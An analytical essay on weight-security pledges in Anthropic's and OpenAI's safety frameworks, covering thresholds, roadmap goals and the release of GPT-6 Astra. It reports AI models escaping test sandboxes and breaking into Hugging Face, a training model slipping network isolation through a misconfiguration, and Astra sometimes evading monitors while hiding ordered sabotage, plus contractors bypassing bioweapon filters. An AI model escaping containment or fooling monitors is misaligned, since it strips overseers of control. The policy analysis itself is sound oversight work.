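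Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had long advocated "if-then" commitments (promises to add safeguards if a model gains a certain ability), was more enthusiastic about the change than many of its reluctant supporters. He regretted the political environment but was glad to have the new policy. He thought the old one had done some things very well but also had perverse effects, which might grow as models became more capable. He did not think either policy could keep risks low while it was voluntary.

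At least two such effects are plausible. One is the incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold, which Williams and Freund describe. The other is the temptation to set an easy standard, which a company will always face if it writes its own standard and has to stop when it fails to meet it. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have betrayed the policy's intention.

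The November announcement gives this argument some support. Anthropic declared that its models had crossed a threshold roughly corresponding to one that required at least ASL-4 security under its old policy, and it did so after that requirement had been dropped. The declaration may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Declaring also still has consequences, including a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, so Anthropic retains some incentive to avoid it.

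Anthropic could have kept the duty and reduced the incentive by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company's reluctance would then have mattered much less. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction by giving the Trust a say over outside reviewers. But Anthropic's executives still make the decision, and the reviewers can comment on it but cannot require the company to build anything.

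### SL5 in the argument, SL4 in the recommendation

Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community, to show how hard the upper levels would be to reach alone. But Anthropic recommends SL4 and will not commit to it alone, and RAND did not judge SL4 to be out of reach. RAND's judgment of SL5 therefore cannot explain why Anthropic declined to promise SL4.

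The quotation is more relevant to the policy that Anthropic was replacing. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 was probably closer to SL5, and ASL-5 would presumably have been even stricter. If Anthropic had completed the old policy in its original spirit, it might well have promised a level of security that it could not provide.

Even then, Anthropic could have kept its promise by not training or deploying the models that required safeguards it did not have. An impossible safeguard makes an if-then promise impossible to keep only if the company has already ruled out stopping. The argument from SL5 therefore depends on the collective action argument, which is Anthropic's reason for thinking that it should not have to stop alone.

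The recommendation itself contains a second mismatch. For automated research, Anthropic says a developer should be able to show that theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if "top-tier states" back the thieves. It says this would likely mean security roughly in line with SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop only those states' ordinary operations. A model that could do the work of a large research team seems very likely to become a top-priority target, which calls for SL5. A developer could therefore follow Anthropic's security recommendation and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic asks for.

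As a partial solution, Anthropic says that security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime, and that parties inside it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If every leading state joined, the remaining attackers might be weak enough for SL4 to stop them.

That would require a great deal of trust, because a government can sign an agreement on AI safety and continue to spy on the other parties. The regime would have to restrain intelligence services as well as developers. In late 2026, the two leading AI powers were still at an early stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is much less than a promise not to steal each other's models. Until such a regime exists, the strongest plausible attackers include the states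 themselves, and on Anthropic's own reasoning its recommendation should come closer to SL5.

Because the recommendation uses the words "roughly" and "likely", Anthropic can read it that way. But a developer that wants to follow it needs to know whether to plan for SL4 or SL5, and the wording is no clearer on this than "state-level adversaries" was in the old policy.

### What critics said, and the replies

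Press reports in February focused on the dropped promise to pause. Semafor, for example, reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic went slightly further and now says that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in cases that its commitments do not cover.

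This does not answer the objection, because every company is free to pause. The old promise was valuable because it let outsiders know in advance what Anthropic would do when pausing would hurt its business. They can't learn that from a promise to consider pausing.

A better reply is that in November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model until January, to strengthen the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was a substantial time in so close a race, Mathur reports. He might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei called such steps voluntary and unilateral, and said that Anthropic hoped to formalise them over time.

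So Anthropic held back a model although no rule plainly required it to, partly because of weight security. The delay also weakens the collective action argument somewhat, since the company evidently thought it could stop for six weeks without letting careless competitors take the lead. But Anthropic chose the length itself, and six weeks is short compared with the years that some defences against states may take. Amodei still regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and favours slowing it down.

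The blogger thezvi complained that, in the years before the rewrite, Anthropic prepared poorly for ASL-4 and changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy openly, before it reached the higher levels, and that the alternative was to leave in place a promise it expected to break. This is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, but a weaker one to the charge of poor preparation, because a company that can't finish the work by a certain date could have started some of it earlier.

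"Before we reach these higher levels" also makes the timing look slightly better than it was. By then, Anthropic had been reporting for months that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds. It replaced the duty while it was still unclear whether the duty applied, which is more honest than waiting until it clearly did. But the timing is also what one would expect if Anthropic wanted to avoid the cost of meeting the duty.

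People also disagreed about what the promise had meant. Some readers had understood if-then commitments as a way to get companies to pause voluntarily, and they saw the new policy as a retreat. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such commitments had always treated them mainly as a route to regulation, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The 2023 policy did have an escape clause, although it covered only extreme emergencies. But readers had good grounds to expect a delay, because Karnofsky's own earlier definition of an if-then commitment included a promise to delay development or deployment, if necessary, until the safeguards were in place.

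## Anthropic's security work and capability findings since the change

Anthropic's old policy required it to strengthen its security once it found that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Since February 2026, the company has set dated security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and, on a separate schedule, reported in system cards and Risk Reports how close its models are to the thresholds. The two schedules are independent unless one of the narrow duties to delay applies.

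### Two "moonshot" projects

In the first version of the roadmap, Anthropic promised to begin one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April, because the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and altered roadmap goals, lists seven candidates. Several resemble measures from RAND's upper levels, such as confidential computing throughout a model's development, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs, and a system in which nobody handles the raw weights directly.

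On 2 April Anthropic announced it had started two projects. One imitated its own work on a small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The other, provable inference, was not on the February list.

In the first phase of this project, Anthropic planned to list the components it needed and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that the people involved could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said its first discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were "a feasible path forward inside the next 1-2 years", the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

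That remark is probably the most informative one in the roadmap. RAND's lists for the upper levels depend heavily on isolation, and Anthropic, a leading developer, doubted that it could isolate its networks before some point between May 2027 and May 2028. This was only a first impression, which Anthropic hoped to firm up when the study was finished.

Postponing the study was defensible, since attackers take the easiest way in and a mock-up does not protect the weights. But Anthropic was also supposed to learn from the study how long isolation would take, which a developer must know to work out when it has to start. The postponement delayed that estimate by four and a half months.

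On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the project's substance. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had also examined which systems would take longest to change, drawn up an inventory of controls, and begun putting them into production. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work".

"Broadly" seems a fair description. The first phase required only an inventory and an estimate, and Anthropic went further by building something. But physical protection had been part of the project since February, and developers have to plan buildings years ahead. Anthropic also did not publish the timeline or how much productivity would be lost, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is still as sceptical as it was in May. It has good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret, but a rough figure for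 lost research time would be little help to someone trying to steal the weights.

One sign that the scepticism has eased is that Anthropic plans to run inference systems, which produce a finished model's answers, in isolated environments "in the near future". This is probably easier than isolating research, where people constantly change the code. However, the company gave no date, and it removed the moonshot goal from the roadmap without replacing it, so its public goals no longer include a deadline for isolated networks.

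### Checking which weights produced an answer

The second project addresses the danger that an attacker who gets into Anthropic's systems could alter the weights rather than steal them, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker's aims. The altered model might behave normally almost all the time, so nobody would notice the change from its answers.

Anthropic now calls the technique inference verification. It is meant to expose such a swap by checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights. In principle, a developer could rerun a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, some of which should differ if someone has changed the weights. Anthropic says its prototype works on the systems that serve its customers. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal traffic in tokens,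 the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which makes later changes to the text detectable. The company has found one very rare and harmless glitch through these signatures.

None of this prevents someone from copying the weights. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so every answer from Anthropic's own machines would still pass the check, and the thief would run the stolen model on other machines, where nobody checks the answers. The technique might help in one case, where a thief smuggles out pieces of the weights disguised as ordinary answers, because those answers would differ from the ones the model should have given. But Anthropic's stated reason for the project was tampering, so only one of its two moonshots was mainly about theft of the weights, which the pledge is meant to prevent.

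### The hardening goal for July 2027

Most of the work against theft now falls under a goal called "Leveling up across the board", due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the important security improvements on a list it has drawn up. It describes the result as a major hardening of its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights or its training. In October it added the security of its computing platforms and physical security at data centres, because it is building more data centres of its own.

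Anthropic does not say which class of attacker the improvements should stop, so it could reach the goal and still be unable to claim SL4, let alone SL5. Aiming for a "strong majority" of the improvements is also hard to reconcile with the company's own explanation that security depends on the weakest link, since the weaknesses that remain may be the ones an intelligence service would look for. The target makes sense as a way of managing a large project, but an outsider can learn little from it about whether a state could steal the weights in July 2027.

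An incident in the spring of 2026 shows why Anthropic gave priority to ordinary improvements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, but the route had been open for several weeks, and the contractors who used it were far less capable than a state program.

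Anthropic's security work seems to have sped up in the autumn. Mathur reports that when Anthropic postponed its next big training run to January, it also announced highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. The replacement work addresses a known weakness, since RAND had doubted that popular machine-learning software would survive a strict security review. Amodei described the 18,000 figure as typical of what AI is now finding across the industry, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

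Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they come largely from the teams that make the company's models more capable, so the transfer should speed up alignment and security work and slow capability development.

### What counts as automated research

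The threshold that matters most for state attackers is the one for automated research. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, and it must be plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

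The "normal rate" is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Anthropic has had to explain twice what doubling means. In version 3.0 it wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic made clear that it meant the progress itself. The policy now gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

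Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81

Progress multiplies from year to year, so two years at the normal ninefold rate amount to 81-fold progress. Achieving that in one year is much harder than doubling researchers' output. If AI doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, but the company can still buy computing power only at the usual speed, algorithms improve ninefold in a year and computing power grows threefold. The total is 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half years of normal progress. To reach 81, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which normally takes three years.

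Under the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI and AI doubled it back to normal. It reasons that such a trend could continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

This is reasonable if runaway improvement is the only worry, but it fits weight security poorly. A state that stole the model in this example would get an AI that doubles the speed of research, whatever the overall trend at Anthropic. METR's related criticism of the company's February Risk Report was that its argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not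 done so as of version 3.4.

### From "not met" to "met"

In August 2026 Anthropic still found that it had not reached the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that the company trains without intending to release. A spy would be as interested in such a model as in a product, so the most valuable weights to steal may be those of an unreleased model.

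Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before. According to an article on the trading platform Webull, the company's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning better models no longer score noticeably higher.

The September findings seemed more reassuring. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers, and thought the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. Three weeks later Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was "far from" replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of research that it could attribute to AI. Outside tests were consistent with both assessments.

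METR, which had unusual access to internal data and staff, published its own analysis on 5 November. Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

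Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later, on 9 November, and found that this model did not meet the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected strongly, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently say the factor was below 2 when the range was that wide.

METR's estimate was for Model 4, a newer internal system, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. This difference offers a partial defence, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. Anthropic also undercut the defence a day after publishing its finding on Mythos 5.2, when it told investors that it had met the threshold.

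The two statements can both be true, because a system card assesses one model, while the second route to the threshold concerns the pace of the whole company and includes expected progress. Even so, someone who followed only the system cards would have had little warning before the assessment went from "far from" to "met" in seven weeks. A developer that times its security by such findings would have very little time to prepare.

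### Novel weapons

Anthropic has not declared that any model crosses its other state-related threshold, CB-2, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It calls the ability to help people with basic training make known weapons CB-1.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and, according to Anthropic, did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

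Mythos 5.2 did better in an exercise described in its system card, which thezvi quotes. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody knew what score would have been high enough.

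The low feasibility scores make Anthropic's conclusion plausible. Whether it is correct makes little difference to weight security, because Anthropic's plan for CB-2 does not require defences against state attackers.

### The dates side by side

| Date | Security | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First roadmap, with moonshot projects still to choose | Anthropic considers it plausible "as soon as early 2027" |
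| April and May | Two projects begin; Anthropic postpones the first phase of one and doubts that isolation is feasible within one to two years | Version 3.1 clarifies the threshold |
| August and September | Work on prototypes continues | Not met |
| 19 October | Anthropic reports prototypes, without a focus on physical security | Forecast of "early 2027" unchanged |
| November | Restricted clusters; next training run postponed to January | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |
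| 1 January 2027 | Goal of complete, AI-searched records of internal AI development falls due | |
| 1 July 2027 | Hardening goal falls due | |

Even on the roadmap's forecast, automated research could have arrived up to six months before the hardening goal was due. Anthropic evidently knew this. It writes that it expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time its systems can automate research, and it gives several examples, including the moonshots and the monitoring of internal work but not the hardening goal.

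The forecast then turned out to be slightly late. The gap is more than seven months counting from the announcement to investors, or eleven and a half months if the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026, which METR found plausible.

The gap matters more because the July goal seems to require more than a minor addition to Anthropic's existing defences. The defences it has described in detail are those of ASL-3, which are not meant to stop state programs that specifically target the company. The restricted clusters go further, though Anthropic has not said which attackers they should stop. The draft SL5 standard has a target date of 2028 or 2029, so protection against a state's top-priority operations would probably come later still.

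Anthropic deserves some credit for beginning the prototypes months before it declared the threshold met, because a developer that started only afterward would be in a worse position. It has also tried to slow model development by postponing its training run by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. Both delays are short compared with the seven-month gap.

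thezvi had called the February policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". By that standard Anthropic has done fairly well, since it finished the prototypes by their revised date and published what it had left out. But the plan allows it to have "highly capable" models first and the hardened systems afterwards. If training resumes in January as planned, the weights of the next model will exist for about five months before the hardening goal falls due, and Anthropic will be breaking neither its policy nor its roadmap.

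## OpenAI's Critical level and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had not yet found that any model needed ASL-4 security when it dropped its duty to have that security ready. OpenAI still had its equivalent rule when GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the highest capability level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced this on 1 September 2026 and began releasing the model two days later. Astra is therefore a real test of a deferred pledge, although OpenAI had never said clearly which attackers its Critical security would have to stop.

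### Security in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model two ratings in each of four areas, including cybersecurity. The pre-mitigation rating measured the model's danger without safeguards, and the post-mitigation rating measured its danger with them. Both used a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

OpenAI based its security requirements on a model's risk rating before safeguards were applied. This made sense because someone who steals the weights can avoid most of the safeguards. If a model reached the High level in any area, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its networks and computers to prevent such theft. It had to finish by the time the model reached High. OpenAI thought this might require immediately limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. Its own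 security team would both build and assess the controls.

OpenAI set no separate security standard for critical models. It promised to make a model more capable only if mitigations reduced the remaining risk to high or below, and those mitigations had to be in place by the time the model reached the critical level. Work that made the model safer could continue.

One of OpenAI's worked examples is close to what happened in 2026. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The company stops training until it has mitigations, and adds security against theft "by all newly relevant actors". If the company can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms that the mitigations are good enough before the model reaches Critical.

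OpenAI described the attacker only as "all newly relevant actors." In a milder example, about persuasion, it counted foreign disinformation groups among the likely thieves. States surely belong on the list for a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself, but OpenAI did not say so.

OpenAI also wrote that hardening security needs "adequate lead time", and it planned to forecast dangerous capabilities so that it could start that work early.

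### The halt clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. For High, OpenAI listed nearly two pages of security practices, including strict limits on access, multi-factor login, several approvals for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular audits by outside firms. These are mostly standard at a well-run technology company, and OpenAI aligned them with general standards such as ISO 27001. OpenAI intended them to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from amateur hackers to intelligence services. RAND considered standard practice too weak against a determined state, so High security offers little defence against one.

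OpenAI's 2025 text had no list of security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", so development would stop until the controls existed at least on paper. The text uses nearly identical wording for Critical models in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement.

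| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security at High | Hardening against theft, finished by the time the model reaches high | A list of general security practices |
| Security at Critical | In an example, measures against theft by all newly relevant actors | Not specified |
| Attackers named | In an example, foreign disinformation groups | External and internal adversaries |
| If Critical controls do not exist | No further capability work until mitigations bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified the controls |
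| Outside checks | Audits of ratings and mitigations, as often as OpenAI's advisers or leaders ask | Regular security audits at High |

On its face, this was stricter than Anthropic's policy at the time, which had detailed steps for late security only at ASL-3. But OpenAI could end its halt by writing a document. The framework did require elsewhere that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development, which presumably means that they work, though OpenAI would judge this for itself. OpenAI also left open whether "further development" meant only the model that had reached Critical or every model like it, and it put the halt in a column of "guidelines".

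OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, and it could have used that update to explain publicly what security the Critical level required. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but a reader in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI would publish the missing standard before it had a Critical model.

The 2025 text is also weaker on preparation. OpenAI said it would begin work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold. In the part on AI self-improvement, it acknowledged that security for the Critical level would take large investments, and that it needed to make significant progress on them by the time a model reached High. It did not say this in the part on cybersecurity, although protecting weights from theft takes much the same work whichever threshold a model has crossed.

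OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as setting "stronger requirements". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it rarely stated how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. The post also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes Critical as the level at which a developer should stop training, ideally return to an earlier version of the model, and if necessary delete it. That is stricter than anything OpenAI wrote, since even the 2023 text allowed work to continue with enough mitigations.

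### Twenty-eight days

In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed them one by one under tighter controls.

Astra's own results came in a few weeks later. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber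 capabilities* (2026) made clear that this conclusion was not yet a formal finding.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training met the new requirements but that a significant number of tasks remained on hold. It also said OpenAI would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly called this a rewrite. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, 28 days after first concluding that it might be Critical.

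| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use the internet | From July, until each met new controls | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To harden its research systems after the break-in |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August, in stages | Astra might be Critical |
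| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set higher safety and security requirements for the training environment |

OpenAI lost time and money to these pauses. But the two-week pause that attracted attention was a response to agents escaping from a test, and it would have made sense even if Astra had been much weaker. Only the Astra pause in August followed clearly from the threshold. It is also the only one that OpenAI publicly linked to protecting the weights, and the weights were just one item in a longer list.

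### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

Under the 2025 definition, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In 2023, the condition about unknown flaws covered "all software projects", so the new definition made Critical easier to reach. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid ever declaring it.

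OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the best evidence, which came from two experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. The model had the source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. In one experiment, it broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In the other, it took no more than 12 hours to find an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

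Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 most realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system also do not clearly count as "many" systems. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the Critical level, much as Anthropic argued about CBRN-4 when its results were close to the warning line, but it chose not to.

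OpenAI deserves credit for this, but its finding committed it only to a standard that it had not published and could still shape. A finding by Anthropic that a model needed ASL-4 would have committed Anthropic to stopping theft by states. OpenAI did take on some burden, since the new monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored, but it did not have to rebuild its data centres.

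The finding also matters for protecting the weights, because Astra has the hacking skills that an intelligence service would want and that Anthropic's 2025 thresholds did not cover.

A model like Astra might also help attackers break in and steal weights. OpenAI tested it on 22 pieces of software inspired by those in the company's internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. The 10 included one of three "egress proxies", which filter the data leaving a network, so they are an obvious place to try to stop stolen weights. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, because it has other layers of defence. That may well be true, but an attacker with a comparable model could look for flaws in those layers too.

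### Misuse, runaway agents and theft

OpenAI describes many of its measures for Astra as "safeguards" or "security", but they address different problems. *Path to Astra* lists malicious people using the model and the model acting without permission as routes to severe cyber harm, but not theft of the weights.

| | Misuse by customers | Unauthorised acts by the model | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
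| Main measures | Training to refuse; classifiers; vetting for advanced cyber work | Isolated research systems; monitors that can stop a task; alignment tests before internal use | Encryption; tighter access; limits on outgoing data; detection of copying; an insider-risk program |
| Whom the measures should stop | Small operations and well-resourced attackers | OpenAI's own models | Not stated |
| Outside testers named | Four private companies; SecureBio, for biology | The UK's AI Security Institute, on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | None |

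The most visible measures at the release were limits on customers. OpenAI at first opened advanced cyber work only to a group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In an OpenAI test that asked for working demonstrations of software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

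Such limits make theft more attractive, and the incentive grows as the limits become more effective. A foreign intelligence service that cannot buy Astra's full abilities has to fool the vetting or steal the model, and theft would bypass nearly all of the limits. Even good protection against misuse is therefore no substitute for protection against theft.

Containing the company's own agents overlaps more with protecting the weights, because weights are harder to steal from a research cluster with no route to the internet. OpenAI designed its new network isolation so that one compromised task would not give access to the internet or to other internal networks, which would also slow a human intruder.

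But OpenAI built this isolation to contain a model running inside the cluster. State attackers can get in through an employee's login, a bribed engineer or a sabotaged chip, and isolating individual tasks does little against any of these. OpenAI also cannot completely isolate the copies of Astra that serve customers, because they have to send out answers.

A spy could also exploit a weakness that OpenAI found while studying containment. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks and hide them, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI was worried about a model doing this on its own initiative, but a spy who took over an employee's coding agent could order it to. Monitors that checked the model's actions as well as its reasoning did better, and in two of the tests they caught it every time.

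### What OpenAI disclosed about the weights

OpenAI has said little about how it protects Astra's weights. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "checkpoint encryption" in a list of internal measures. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key. The system card also lists tighter access controls, restrictions on outgoing data and "dedicated detections and controls" against copying of the weights. OpenAI also has teams that investigate intruders and insiders.

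These measures are sensible, and several resemble what Anthropic had reported for ASL-3 more than a year earlier. How much they would hinder a state depends on details that OpenAI did not publish. Encryption, for example, does not help much against an intruder who controls a machine running the model.

OpenAI also did not say which attackers the controls should stop. It published no equivalent of SL4 or SL5, and did not use the word "state" when describing its security controls. The card does mention that state programs might misuse Astra for biological weapons, but that concerns misuse by customers. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI considers the weights safe from a criminal gang, a state's ordinary operations, or a state that has made Astra a top priority.

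Most of the checking was internal. OpenAI wrote a confidential Safeguards Report and sent it to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint. The group made a recommendation, and the leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A board committee can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework requires regular outside audits of security at the High level, so auditors may have examined some of these controls, but OpenAI named no auditor for weight security and published no audit results.

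The timing suggests that OpenAI relied on measures it could introduce quickly. On 7 August, it was still implementing the stronger protection for the weights, although Astra already existed and had done well enough in tests to cause alarm. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights in July, the encryption added in August would not have protected that copy.

Twenty-eight days is also far too short to build the upper levels of weight security from scratch. The group drafting the SL5 standard is aiming for a lead time of 21 to 45 months, and new buildings or audited hardware take longer than a month at any level. OpenAI could have started earlier, because it had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February. That gave it roughly six months' notice, the same as in its 2023 example, but its August and September posts describe no work on Critical security from those months.

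### New procedures after the release

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, a model in training exploited a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses to get past the network isolation and gain limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

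OpenAI quickly caught this containment failure, but a gap that lets a model out could also let data out, if only slowly. A single configuration error was enough to bypass the new isolation, which OpenAI had described as one of the main protections for its research environment.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment in the recording, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the monitoring would detect agents that behave the same way, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a patient human spy.

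The fullest later statement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access, cuts whole research clusters off from the internet, and requires safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to customers. It has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

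Cutting research clusters off from the internet is a significant step for weight security too, since isolation is central to RAND's upper levels. OpenAI's stated reason, though, was to contain its models. It is unclear whether the company has added any of this to a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviewed a report on every covered model before release.

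### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

OpenAI says it followed the framework. It found that Astra might be Critical, paused work that did not meet stronger requirements, delayed parts of the release, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" tougher security requirements for research, and it applied the strictest of them to Astra. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the halt clause worked as written, because Astra work that met the standard could continue and the rest had to wait. The clause did not require OpenAI to publish the standard.

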